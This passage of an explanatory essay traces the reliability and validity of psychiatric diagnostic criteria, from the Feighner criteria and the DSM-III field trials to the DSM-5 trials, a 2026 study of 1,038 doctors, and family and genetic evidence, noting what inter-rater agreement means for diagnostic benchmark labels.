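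Spitzer then developed the Research Diagnostic Criteria (RDC) with Robins and the psychologist Jean Endicott, because he needed common rules for a study of depression at several hospitals. They revised some of the Feighner criteria and added disorders, and Robins kept asking for the evidence for each addition. Spitzer (1989), in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry*, recalls that clinicians using the RDC agreed considerably better than those in earlier studies, and that this success made it possible to put explicit criteria into the DSM-III.

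Spitzer, who was in charge of the new manual, persuaded its task force to adopt explicit criteria throughout. One member objected that such criteria belonged only in research. The DSM-III appeared in 1980 with criteria for nearly all of its more than 200 disorders. The St. Louis group had spent years following patients with a handful of conditions, but nobody had comparable evidence for most of the disorders in the manual.

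### Major depression as a rule

*Research Diagnostic Criteria*, a historical appendix from the International Network for the History of Neuropsychopharmacology, gives adapted versions of the Feighner and RDC rules. The table compares them with the DSM-III rule for a major depressive episode and omits some details.

| | Feighner criteria | RDC | DSM-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential feature | Low or irritable mood | Low or irritable mood, or pervasive loss of interest | Low or irritable mood, or loss of interest |
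| Symptoms needed, out of eight | Five for "definite", four for "probable" | Five for "definite", four for "probable" | Four |
| Minimum duration | One month | One week for "probable", more than two weeks for "definite" | Two weeks |
| Examples of exclusions | Earlier psychiatric disorder or grave physical illness (the diagnosis becomes "secondary" depression) | Signs suggesting schizophrenia | Schizophrenia, an organic cause, ordinary grief |

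The eight symptoms are nearly the same in each set: changes in appetite or weight, changes in sleep, tiredness, agitation or slowing down, loss of interest, guilt, poor concentration, and thoughts of death or suicide. A clinician using the DSM-III checks for low mood or loss of interest, counts the symptoms that have been present nearly every day for two weeks, and diagnoses a major depressive episode if there are at least four and no exclusion applies.

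Suppose a man has felt sad for three weeks. He sleeps badly, is always tired, blames himself for everything and cannot concentrate at work. He has gone to a doctor for help, and none of the exclusions applies. With four symptoms over three weeks, he has a major depressive episode under the DSM-III. Under the RDC he has "probable" depression, because a "definite" diagnosis requires five symptoms. He does not yet have depression under the Feighner criteria, but if nothing changes he will have "probable" depression in a little over a week.

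Two clinicians who know these facts and apply the same rules should reach the same diagnosis, and they would agree equally well whether the threshold were three symptoms or six.

### What the rules standardise

In *The Selling of DSM* (1992), Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins, two long-standing critics of the DSM, discuss why clinicians disagree. Criterion variance arises when clinicians disagree about which information matters and which diagnosis it supports. Information variance arises when they ask different questions, get different answers to the same question, or interpret an answer differently.

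Explicit criteria address criterion variance. Under the DSM-II, two psychiatrists who heard the same story could disagree about whether the sad man's reaction was excessive. The DSM-III replaced that judgement with a symptom count. But the criteria don't ensure that a clinician asks about guilt or that the patient admits to it. Structured interviews, which give clinicians set questions, can reduce this information variance, but they are separate from the criteria.

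Two clinicians who apply the DSM-III rule perfectly can still disagree often, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose they interview the sad man separately. Both notice his mood, and each has a 90% chance of discovering each of his four symptoms. A clinician must find all four to diagnose depression, and the chance of that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The two clinicians will therefore agree only about 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). If he had all eight symptoms, each clinician could miss up to four without changing the diagnosis, and they would agree more than 99% of the time.

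Criteria therefore work best for severe, typical patients. Many people who see a psychiatrist are close to a diagnostic threshold, and their diagnosis can change if the clinician forgets to ask one question.

### The field trials

To test drafts of the DSM-III, its developers asked clinicians around the country to pair up with a colleague, diagnose several patients independently and send in the results. *DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer, Forman and Nee, 1979) reported on the first phase, which included 281 adults. Clinicians using the manual recorded different kinds of information on separate "axes". Axis I was for most mental disorders, such as schizophrenia and depression, and axis II for personality disorders and specific developmental disorders.

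Some pairs of clinicians attended a joint interview with the patient, and others saw the patient separately. Spitzer and Forman (1979) reported the results for two further axes that did not contain diagnoses.

| Overall kappa | Joint interviews | Separate interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Axis I: most mental disorders | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Axis II: personality and specific developmental disorders | 0.61 | 0.54 |
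| Axis IV: severity of stress in the patient's life | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Axis V: best level of functioning in the past year | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Agreement was higher in joint interviews on every axis, as we should expect, because a joint interview removes most of the information variance. If the interviewer forgets to ask about guilt, neither clinician hears about it, and if the patient plays down his drinking, he misleads them both. The observer may also guess from the questions what the interviewer suspects. In the sad man's case, two clinicians who recorded the same answers at a joint interview would always agree, but about a third of the time they would agree that he did not have depression.

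Separate interviews are closer to what happens when a patient sees a second doctor, so 0.66 is the better estimate of how much a DSM-III diagnosis depended on the clinician. It may slightly understate the manual's reliability, since a patient can improve or remember something new between interviews. The difference between 0.78 and 0.66 is only a rough measure of information variance, because the two kinds of interview involved different patients.

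Psychiatrists who label a benchmark case from the same transcript are much like the pairs in joint interviews, because they all have the same information and none of them can ask for more. But sharing the same information doesn't guarantee high agreement. The developers also had clinicians diagnose written case summaries, and agreement was lower than in the live interviews, perhaps because the summaries left out details that would have settled the diagnosis.

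The trials had few safeguards against inflated agreement. Clinicians chose which patients to include, and the developers trusted them to work independently and report every case. Choosing patients can raise kappa greatly, even if nobody means to cheat. If the two clinicians from the calculation above assessed 100 patients, 50 with all eight symptoms of depression and 50 with none, kappa would be almost 1. If 25 of the depressed patients had only four symptoms, kappa would drop to about 0.77, although the clinicians would be no less skilled. A busy psychiatrist who wanted good examples might easily have picked clear cases.

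Missing reports could have had a similar effect. The example of 100 patients in the first section had 20 disagreements and a kappa of 0.60. If the clinicians had failed to send in six of the disagreements, three in each direction, kappa would have been 0.70. There is no evidence that anyone in the trials did this, but the design could not have revealed it.

Most diagnoses also had few patients. Only three categories seem to have had at least 25: personality disorders (kappa 0.54), affective disorders as a whole (0.59), and major affective disorders (0.65). The developers published no confidence intervals, so readers could not easily see how uncertain the kappas for the other categories were.

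### Reliability first, validity later

Spitzer, Forman and Nee wrote that agreement was generally higher than in earlier studies and that this "may be due to" several changes, including the new criteria, fuller descriptions of the disorders, and the separation of axis I from axis II. Because these changes happened together, the trials could not show how much the criteria contributed.

The DSM-III promised "far greater reliability" than the DSM-II. Gerald Klerman, a prominent psychiatrist, went further in 1984, writing that "in principle, the reliability problem has been solved."

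None of these statements was a claim that the trials had validated the categories. According to Montero-Espinoza, the task force knew that validity mattered but had too little information about possible validators, so it treated validation as a later step and hoped that better agreement would lead to it. The plan was sensible in one respect, because researchers who want to compare the relatives of people with schizophrenia in St. Louis and New York must first select similar patients in both cities, and common criteria help them do so. Better agreement also raises the ceiling on correlations with outside measures. If we treat kappa as the reliability, as before, the ceiling for an axis I diagnosis was about 0.81 with separate interviews.

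But agreement only makes that research easier. Somebody still has to do it, and the criteria have to change if the results are bad. A committee may be reluctant to change them once clinicians, insurers and researchers have all adopted them.

Surís and colleagues describe the St. Louis group as working in the opposite order. In their account, Robins and Guze began with a procedure for establishing validity, and Feighner and colleagues "demonstrated validity" for their criteria. Researchers could not measure agreement properly until they had structured interviews, which took a few more years to develop. On this view, the DSM-III inherited criteria that already had evidence of validity, and the field trials added the missing evidence of agreement.

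The claim of "demonstrated validity" is partly true, but it is too strong for the criteria as a whole. Before 1972, the group had re-examined people with hysteria after six to eight years, using nearly the same criteria, and 90% still had the diagnosis. The group later did similar work, including *A Follow-up and Family Study of Schizophrenia* (Guze, Cloninger and colleagues, 1983), in which researchers re-examined clinic patients and interviewed their relatives without knowing the original diagnoses. But the group called its criteria tentative, and it does not appear to have tested whether five symptoms of depression distinguished an illness better than four or six, or whether six months was the right minimum for schizophrenia.

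Critics, including Sadler, Hulgus and Agich, have accused the DSM's architects of preferring reliability to validity. Spitzer disputed this in 2001, and *Hindsight, foresight, and having it both ways*, their reply, summarises his points. He held that the goals of the DSM-III were not "inherently" in conflict and complained that critics had failed to offer a workable alternative. The second point was fair, since the vague descriptions in the DSM-II had no better claim to validity, but the lack of a better manual is not evidence that the DSM-III's categories are valid.

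### How large was the gain?

Kirk and Kutchins doubted even that the DSM-III had improved agreement between clinicians. In *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* (1994), they pointed out that no study had directly compared it with an earlier edition. A fair test might have randomly assigned pairs of clinicians to one manual or the other and given them similar patients. Instead, the developers compared their own results with those of older studies, which had used different patients, clinicians and methods.

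Kirk and Kutchins also object to the words that Spitzer and his colleagues used to describe kappa values. In 1974, Spitzer and Fleiss re-analysed older studies, found an average kappa of 0.52, and concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis was "not good". They could have stressed that clinicians had done better than chance for every diagnosis in every study. After the field trials, the developers described agreement for most classes of disorder as "quite good". Yet the labels in the 1974 paper had no fixed cut-offs and covered overlapping ranges of kappa. The kappa of 0.66 from separate interviews falls within the ranges that Kirk and Kutchins worked out for both "only satisfactory" and "no better than fair".

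They also object that the trials measured agreement on broad classes of disorder. If one clinician diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and the other narcissistic personality disorder, the trial recorded perfect agreement on "personality disorder". Their other complaint is that some high kappas came from very few patients. Of the 13 kappas for children on axis I in the first phase, six were 1.0, but three of those came from a single patient each, one from two patients and two from four.

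Kirk and Kutchins put most weight on a later study of the DSM-III-R, the 1987 revision. Several of the manual's developers took part, and conditions strongly favored agreement. The researchers trained experienced interviewers over several rounds, gave them a structured interview and checked recordings of their practice sessions. Pairs of interviewers then assessed 592 people at seven sites in the United States and Germany. The average kappa was 0.61 for the 390 patients and 0.37 for the 202 people who were not psychiatric patients. Kirk and Kutchins concluded that reliability had "improved very little in three decades."

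This conclusion may be too harsh. Kappa tends to fall when a disorder is rare, and most disorders are rare among people who are not patients, so the 0.37 does not show that the interviewers were careless. The use of broad classes is also a weaker objection to the claim that agreement improved, because the 1974 figures covered broad categories too. For affective disorders as a group, kappa was 0.41 in the older studies and 0.59 in the field trials. The patients and clinicians differed, and the trials had the weaknesses described above, but a difference of that size is consistent with a real improvement.

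Spitzer was still defending the results in 2012, when he, Janet Williams and Endicott wrote a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, that held up the DSM-III trials as the standard DSM-5 should match. The letter was not a reply to Kirk and Kutchins and could not supply the direct comparison they had asked for. Overall, the evidence supports a moderate gain in agreement, at least among volunteers who had just received new criteria and knew they were in a trial. It does not support Klerman's claim that the problem had been solved.

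### Criteria in the clinic

Explicit criteria can raise agreement only if clinicians use them, and many do not check them routinely. Rocha Neto, Lessa and colleagues (2024), in *Operational criteria application does not change clinicians' opinion on the diagnosis*, studied trainee psychiatrists at a leading teaching hospital in Rio de Janeiro. The trainees recorded diagnoses with ICD-10 codes, but they normally chose the code by comparing the patient with a prototype, a mental picture of a typical case. A code in a patient's record may therefore mean only that the patient resembled a doctor's prototype of the disorder.

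In the study, 17 trainees each checked the diagnoses of their last five patients, 85 in all, against the ICD-10 criteria. The paper's title is based on a statistical test that found no significant change. Yet the trainees changed 29.4% of their diagnoses, and about a fifth of the diagnoses changed in a way that could affect treatment.

These results are compatible because the test compared only the total number of patients in each diagnostic group before and after the check. If ten patients move from depression to anxiety and ten others move the other way, the totals stay the same and the test detects no change, even though 20 patients have a new diagnosis. Kappa between the trainees' diagnoses before and after the check, calculated from the published table, is about 0.63. This is slightly below the 0.66 for separate interviews in the DSM-III trials, even though each trainee was compared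 with themselves.

The study was small, and all the trainees worked at one hospital. They were also reviewing their own work, which may have made them reluctant to admit a mistake. Rocha Neto and colleagues could not be sure that everyone had applied the criteria as instructed. The changes varied widely by diagnosis. Nineteen of 20 patients with a diagnosis in the schizophrenia group stayed in it, but seven of 12 with a diagnosis of depression moved to another group, three of them to bipolar disorder.

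## Agreement measured again: the DSM-5 field trials and a 2026 study of 1,038 doctors

Before it published the DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested clinicians' agreement again, with a design that fixed most of the weaknesses of the DSM-III trials. Clarke, Narrow and colleagues (2013) describe it in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I*. Staff at eleven academic centres screened patients in the order they arrived for routine visits, so clinicians could not pick clear examples of a disorder. Each patient was scheduled for separate interviews with two randomly assigned clinicians, between four hours and two weeks apart. Neither clinician had met the patient before, and neither knew the patient's existing diagnosis or the other clinician's answer. The trials included 279 clinicians and 2,246 patients, and more than 86% of the patients returned for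 the second interview.

The clinicians, who had about four hours of training, interviewed patients in their usual way and then went through the criteria on a computer checklist. The DSM-5 trials included patients with several disorders or a confusing mixture of symptoms. The DSM-IV trials of the 1990s had excluded those patients and used highly trained interviewers.

If only 5% of a clinic's patients have a disorder, a random sample must include about 560 patients to contain the 28 cases needed for a reasonably precise kappa. Each centre therefore grouped its patients by existing diagnosis or symptoms, sampled the rarer groups more heavily, and weighted the results to match the clinic's normal mix of patients. Without the weighting, the extra patients with rare disorders could have distorted kappa.

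### The results

In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) report usable kappas for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and eight in children. The table shows some of them.

| Diagnosis | Kappa (95% confidence interval) | Kappas at individual centres |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.88) | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder, in children | 0.69 (0.58 to 0.79) | 0.66, 0.72 |
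| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.67) | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 (0.43 to 0.66) | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Major depression, in adults | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.35) | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36) | 0.20 |
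| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, in adults | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.09) | −0.04, 0.19 |

The version of kappa used in the trials has a simple interpretation. It is the chance of a second positive diagnosis when the first clinician said "yes", minus the chance of one when the first clinician said "no". If P is the share of patients who receive the diagnosis, the two chances are:

after a "yes": P + kappa × (1 − P)

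after a "no": P × (1 − kappa)

In Houston, P was 0.36 and kappa was 0.25 for major depression. The second clinician therefore had about a 52% chance of diagnosing depression in a patient if the first had diagnosed it, and a 27% chance if the first had not. For PTSD at the same centre, the chances were 82% and 13%.

The criteria for major depression had not changed since the DSM-IV, so new wording can't explain its poor result. Regier and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to patients having several disorders at once. For example, one clinician might find that a veteran meets the criteria for PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalised anxiety disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They would agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, adds that the criteria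 for depression cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment.

The DSM-III had avoided some of these disagreements by ranking disorders. A diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression could rule out a diagnosis of generalised anxiety or panic disorder, so a clinician who had made the first did not need to consider the second. Later editions dropped many of these exclusions because a large population survey had shown that they hid useful information about patients. The change probably made diagnoses more informative but also increased the number of diagnoses on which clinicians could disagree.

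Even a high kappa in these trials may not mean that the diagnosis was correct. Both centres that tested PTSD included a veterans' hospital, and nearly half of the patients screened there already had the diagnosis. In Houston, at least one clinician diagnosed PTSD in 37 of the 39 patients sampled for a mild brain injury. Many of them may well have had both conditions, but clinicians at a veterans' hospital expect to see PTSD, and a shared expectation would raise agreement even where it was wrong. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which clinicians can easily agree on without having identified a single disease.

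Kappas also varied greatly between centres. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, although clinicians at both used the same criteria. A benchmark builder who cites a single reliability figure for a DSM-5 diagnosis is citing an average over particular clinics.

### The dispute over what counts as good

Dementia was the only one of the 23 diagnoses with a kappa above 0.7, the level Spitzer and Fleiss considered satisfactory in 1974. The DSM-5 researchers had chosen a different scale in advance, on which 0.60 to 0.79 was "very good", 0.40 to 0.59 "good", 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" and anything lower "unacceptable". Fourteen diagnoses were at least "good" on this scale. Schizophrenia was rated no better than "fair" in 1974 with a kappa of 0.57, but "good" in 2013 with a kappa of 0.46.

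The argument over this scale began before the results were out. In January 2012, Helena Kraemer, a specialist in study design on the DSM-5 task force, and four colleagues wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous". They called 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and said 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. *A Response to "How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?"* (2012), published in Psychiatric Times, accused them of lowering the standard so that bad results would pass. It also pointed out that the original plan had included a second round of trials, in which the working groups could have rewritten and retested criteria that did badly. The task force had dropped that round after long delays.

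Kraemer and her colleagues had argued that other medical judgements are no more reliable, citing examples such as diagnosing anaemia by looking at the inside of the eyelid (kappas of 0.36 to 0.60) and pelvic examination findings (0.07 to 0.26). Spitzer, Williams and Endicott replied in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* that doctors do not regard such figures as a goal. One of the studies Kraemer cited, on skin infections in children, had described its own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor". Spitzer and his colleagues also argued that the kappa of 0.66 from separate interviews in the DSM-III trials proved that clinicians in ordinary practice could do better.

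Kraemer defended the lower expectations in an interview for *DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability* (2012), an article in the association's newspaper, Psychiatric News. She said earlier testing methods had "likely produced inflated results", and that a rare disorder gives a weak signal that even moderate noise can drown out.

Her first point is a good answer to Spitzer's 0.66, which came from patients the clinicians had chosen themselves. A trial's design can affect kappa a great deal. In *The Italian ICD-11 field trial*, where two clinicians rated the same interview, kappa for schizophrenia was 0.85, compared with 0.46 in the DSM-5 trials, where clinicians interviewed patients separately. The manuals and patients also differed, so the difference in interviews may not explain the whole gap.

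Her second point does not explain the most embarrassing results. Major depression was not rare, since between 19% and 37% of adult patients received the diagnosis at the four centres that tested it. Borderline personality disorder was rare in Toronto, at 4%, yet its kappa there was 0.75.

Rachel Cooper (2014), in *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, argues that no single threshold for agreement suits every use. A marriage counsellor who gives all clients the same talking therapy can tolerate disagreement over whether a client has depression or anxiety, but a researcher who needs every subject to have the same disorder cannot. Benchmark builders are closer to the researcher, because the labels limit how informative their scores can be. If we use kappa as the reliability, as before, a single clinician's DSM-5 diagnosis of major depression could correlate at most about 0.53 with any outside measure.

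Cooper also regrets that the trials did not compare DSM-IV and DSM-5 criteria directly. The task force said a direct comparison would have been too cumbersome. Kirk and Kutchins had made the same complaint about the DSM-III, so psychiatrists had now twice adopted a new manual without knowing whether it improved agreement.

The results affected some of the proposals. Psychiatric News (October 2012) reported that the three diagnoses with "unacceptable" kappas had been heavily revised or were no longer candidates for the manual. The working group kept the criteria for major depression but added labels for patients who also had anxiety or some manic symptoms.

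### Nine written cases

Benchmark annotators usually read a text and cannot question the patient. A study published in July 2026 by Boberg and colleagues tested doctors under similar conditions. The 1,038 doctors worked in adult psychiatry in 19 countries in Europe and South America; 639 were psychiatrists, and most of the others were trainees. Each doctor received two of nine written cases at random and chose a diagnosis from a list of 30 ICD-10 disorders. Together they made 1,902 diagnoses.

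Three of the researchers wrote seven of the cases with help from senior colleagues and agreed on a reference diagnosis for each. Other senior psychiatrists then reviewed these diagnoses. The three researchers adapted the other two cases from a published ICD-10 casebook. The researchers describe the reference diagnoses as informed points of comparison rather than a definitive truth.

The doctors' agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but allows for many raters who have each judged only some of the cases. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. An alpha below 0.67 is poor by Krippendorff's own guidelines, but 0.48 would be "good" on the DSM-5 scale. In *Psykiatere var bare enige om diagnose i litt over halvparten av tilfellene* (Jakobsen, 2026), a Norwegian news article on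 the study, the head of the Norwegian Psychiatric Association called the agreement, if anything, a little impressive.

The doctors matched the reference diagnosis 66% of the time, but the cases differed enormously.

| Case | Reference diagnosis | Doctors who chose it | Most common alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schizophrenia | 37% | Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), 41% |
| 2 | Schizophrenia | 43% | Personality disorder, 45% |
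| 3 | Schizophrenia | 54% | Bipolar disorder, 25% |
| 4 | Schizotypal disorder | 38% | Autism spectrum disorder, 21%; schizophrenia, 13% |
| 5 | Bipolar disorder | 94% | None above 5% |
| 6 | Depression | 88% | None reported separately |
| 7 | Anxiety disorder | 73% | Depression, 17% |
| 8 | OCD | 92% | None reported separately |
| 9 | Personality disorder | 72% | Bipolar disorder, 13% |

The doctors' wrong answers clustered on a few alternatives, whereas random slips would have scattered them across the list. Boberg and colleagues think many doctors fixed on a prominent feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms. The ICD-10 ranks disorders, and the researchers read its rules as putting schizophrenia ahead of OCD in such a case.

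Experience did not seem to improve agreement. Alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for trainees, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and doctors with more than 15 years in practice did not agree significantly more than beginners did. Hiring senior annotators may therefore improve a benchmark's labels less than its builders hope.

Boberg and colleagues did not tell the doctors to work through the ICD-10 criteria, so the results describe how doctors usually diagnose a written case. Agreement might have been higher if they had checked each criterion. The trainees in Rio de Janeiro changed 29% of their diagnoses when they worked through the criteria. Readers of a benchmark paper need to know whether the psychiatrists who labelled the cases applied the criteria or relied on their general impression.

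The researchers suggest that 0.48 is probably close to an upper limit for ordinary practice, because every doctor had the same information and a shortened list of diagnoses. But agreement in ordinary practice may be higher, because a doctor who sees a patient can ask questions to help tell whether an odd belief is an obsession or a delusion. In the DSM-III trials, clinicians agreed less on written summaries than in live interviews.

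### How clear cases raise agreement

The overall figure of 55% combines two groups of cases with very different levels of agreement. If a share *p* of doctors choose a diagnosis, two random doctors will both choose it with probability *p*², and adding these squares across all diagnoses gives the agreement on a case. For case 5, the most common diagnosis alone contributes 0.94², or about 0.88. For case 1, the two main answers contribute 0.41² + 0.37², or about 0.31, and the rest add little.

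Calculated this way from the published percentages, agreement averages about 84% for the three clearest cases (5, 6 and 8) and about 40% for the other six. The same doctors would have produced an alpha of nearly 0.8 in a study of only the three clear cases and about 0.3 in a study of only the other six.

A benchmark builder can produce a similar difference unintentionally. If nine out of ten cases are as clear as the three easy ones and the tenth is like one of the first four, two doctors will agree on about 78% of the benchmark but on only about a third of the difficult cases. Boberg and colleagues deliberately included three cases of schizophrenia because earlier research had found it hard to diagnose. Their 55% would have been higher with a more ordinary mix.

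A majority vote does not reliably recover the reference diagnosis either. The doctors' most common answer was OCD for case 1 and a personality disorder for case 2, and neither matches the reference. A model that gave the reference diagnosis for all nine cases would match about 66% of individual doctors' labels. A model that always gave the doctors' most common answer would do very slightly better, but it would match only seven of the nine reference diagnoses.

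### Leading experts

Specialists can also struggle to diagnose schizophrenia and related conditions. Urkin, Parnas and colleagues (2024), in *Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*, gave 30 leading international experts two written cases based on real patients. Both patients had disorders in the schizophrenia spectrum, which includes schizophrenia and related conditions such as schizotypal disorder. Of the 30 experts, 22 chose a diagnosis in the spectrum for the first case, 12 for the second, and 10 for both.

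Kappa was 0.08, and sorting the published counts into "spectrum" and "other" gives the same value. Kappa is less informative here because all the cases were of one kind, as with Rosenhan's pseudopatients. Even if 27 of the 30 experts had recognised each case, it would have been slightly below zero. The counts of correct answers are better evidence of how hard the cases were.

A follow-up, *Schizophrenia spectrum disorders (SSD)* (2025), gave two such cases to 70 ordinary psychiatrists and psychologists. Only 18% recognised both cases, compared with 33% of the experts. Yet their kappa was higher than the experts', at 0.29. The main reason seems to be that 77% of those who answered missed the second case, which raised their agreement with each other.

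Another analysis of the 30 experts, *Clinical Activity and Psychopathological Knowledge Are Related to Real-World Performance* (2025), found that those with longer clinical experience tended to be more accurate. The relationship was only "nearly" significant, so it is weak evidence against the finding that experience made no difference among Boberg's doctors.

### Routine diagnoses in Copenhagen

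Labels can also come from the routine diagnoses in hospital records. Nordgaard, Jessen and colleagues (2016), in *Variability in clinical diagnoses during the ICD-8 and ICD-10 era*, looked at whether explicit criteria had, as intended, made such diagnoses more uniform across five psychiatric departments in Copenhagen. Each department treated the residents of its own district. From 1980 to 1985 the departments used the ICD-8, which described typical cases, and from 2001 to 2010 they used the explicit research criteria of the ICD-10.

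On the whole, the departments' diagnosis rates did not become more similar. The share of patients discharged with a schizophrenia diagnosis ranged from 10% to 19% across departments in the earlier period and from 19% to 28% in the later one. For mood disorders, the range widened from 12–20% to 20–35%. Diagnoses within each department did not become steadier from year to year either.

This is indirect evidence, because no two departments diagnosed the same patients. Their patients may have differed, and the number of psychiatric beds in the city more than halved between the two periods. Two departments could also report the same share of patients with schizophrenia while disagreeing about who had it. Still, more than 100,000 yearly patient records show no sign of the uniformity that the criteria were supposed to bring.

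In the ICD-10 period, one department diagnosed schizotypal disorder in 7.6% of its patients, while the other four diagnosed it in 1.4% to 2.6%. Some of its senior doctors had been taught by a psychiatrist trained in the United States, who brought the concept of schizotypy to another department in the 1970s. A benchmark that took its labels from the first department's records would contain several times as many patients with this diagnosis as one that used records from any of the other four.

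Local traditions could also have influenced Boberg's reference diagnoses. Julie Nordgaard, who helped write the seven new cases, has long worked with Josef Parnas, a co-author of both the Copenhagen study and the study of experts. Researchers with a strong interest in the schizophrenia spectrum may see it where colleagues in other countries see OCD or a personality disorder, much as psychiatrists in New York once saw schizophrenia where those in London saw mania. But the difficulty was not confined to the cases the researchers wrote, since only 54% of doctors matched the diagnosis for the third schizophrenia case, which came from the casebook. The patient in case 1 is fictional, so nobody can check after five years whether schizophrenia or OCD was the better diagnosis.

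## The DSM categories tested against outside evidence

With real patients, unlike fictional cases, researchers can check how a patient is doing five years later, count the illnesses of brothers and sisters, and look for a marker in the blood or on a brain scan. The American Psychiatric Association asks for such evidence from anyone who proposes a change to the DSM. Its guide lists eleven validators. According to Rodríguez Puente (2026), in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, the guide gives high priority to six of them (illness in the family, biological markers, impairment, stability of the diagnosis, course of illness and response to treatment) without explaining why. Schizophrenia does better on these tests than major depression, but neither has turned out to be a disease with clear boundaries.

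### Illness in the family

If major depression is a distinct illness with inherited causes, the relatives of depressed people should have depression more often than other people do, but should not have other disorders much more often. Rhee, Abrahamsson and colleagues tested this with Swedish health registers in *The risks for major psychiatric disorders in the siblings of probands* (2024). They matched 197,309 people diagnosed with depression to people of the same sex and similar age without the diagnosis, and compared the two groups' siblings.

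| Diagnosis in the sibling | Siblings of depressed people | Siblings of matched controls | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 25.7% | 16.4% | 1.74 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 4.7% | 2.5% | 1.82 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 4.4% | 2.6% | 1.79 |
| Bipolar disorder | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.78 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 8.8% | 5.8% | 1.62 |
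| Schizophrenia | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.42 |

A hazard ratio of 1.74 means that, at any given age, siblings of depressed people were first diagnosed with depression at 1.74 times the rate of siblings of people without depression. Depression runs in families, but having a depressed sibling raised the risk of ADHD, generalised anxiety and bipolar disorder about as much as it raised the risk of depression. The pattern was similar in cousins and in half-siblings who had grown up apart, which suggests that genes explain it better than a shared home does. Rhee and colleagues call the inherited liability "relatively nonspecific".

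The study may even make the diagnosis look more valid than it is. The researchers left out depressed people who also had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder or schizophrenia in the registers, including those who received it years later. A clinician who meets a depressed patient for the first time cannot know whether one of those diagnoses will follow.

Children show a similar pattern. *The risk for major depression and bipolar disorder in the offspring* (Kendler, Sundquist and colleagues, 2026) found a hazard ratio for depression of 1.64 in people with one depressed parent and 1.53 in people with one bipolar parent, but the risk of bipolar disorder was much higher for those with a bipolar parent. Family history therefore helps identify bipolar disorder but does little to show that depression is a separate illness.

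The family evidence is much stronger for schizophrenia. According to figures collected in *The impact of treating parental bipolar disorder and schizophrenia*, children of parents with schizophrenia have about 7.5 times the usual risk of developing it. In a Danish cohort of 2.7 million people, 7% of those with one affected parent developed schizophrenia, as did 27.3% of those with two. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in their liability to a disorder that comes from genetic differences. Twin studies put it at about 80% for schizophrenia, according to *Using iPSC Models to Understand the Role of Estrogen in Neuron–Glia Interactions*, compared with 37% for depression in *The Genetics of Major Depression*.

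High heritability does not prove that a diagnosis corresponds to a single disease. Height is also highly heritable, but no natural cutoff separates tall people from everyone else. Schizophrenia also shares family risk with bipolar disorder. *120th Anniversary of the Kraepelinian Dichotomy of Psychiatric Disorders* describes a study of more than two million Swedish families, in which close relatives of people with either disorder had a higher risk of both.

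### Shared genes

Researchers can also compare the DNA of people with different diagnoses. In a genome-wide association study, they look for common genetic variants that occur more often in people with a disorder than in people without it. They can then use the results for two disorders to calculate a genetic correlation, which is 1 if the same variants raise the risk of both disorders in the same proportions and 0 if the variants' effects on the two disorders are unrelated.

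*Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* (Keser, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found an average genetic correlation of 0.29 across 11 disorders. The correlation was 0.90 for depression and anxiety, and earlier work had put it at 0.68 for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Common genetic variants give little evidence that the labels depression and anxiety name different conditions, though the conditions could still differ in their environmental causes. The best models on LingxiDiagBench could nonetheless sort cases with one label from cases with the other very well. Genetic overlap like this isn't found among all brain disorders, since Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease remained genetically distinct in an earlier analysis that the paper cites.

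In December 2025, Andrew Grotzinger and colleagues published the largest study of this overlap in *Nature*. It covered 14 disorders and 1,056,201 cases, according to the National Elf Service's *Shared genetic patterns found across 14 psychiatric disorders*. A statistical model sorted the disorders into five overlapping groups. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder formed one group, and major depression fell into another with anxiety disorders and PTSD. The other three groups were compulsive disorders, neurodevelopmental disorders and substance use disorders. The five factors behind these groups accounted for about two-thirds of the genetic risk for the individual disorders, according to a University of Oslo press release, *New global study maps shared genetic roots of 14 psychiatric conditions*.

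The main results come from people of European ancestry. Some participants had reported their own diagnoses, but the five-factor model still fitted well without them. The geneticist Javier Costas, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Genetic signals common to 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025), adds that studies often get very large samples by accepting looser diagnoses, which could exaggerate the overlap. If many people in the "depression" sample really had an anxiety disorder, and vice versa, the two samples would look genetically alike even if the disorders were not.

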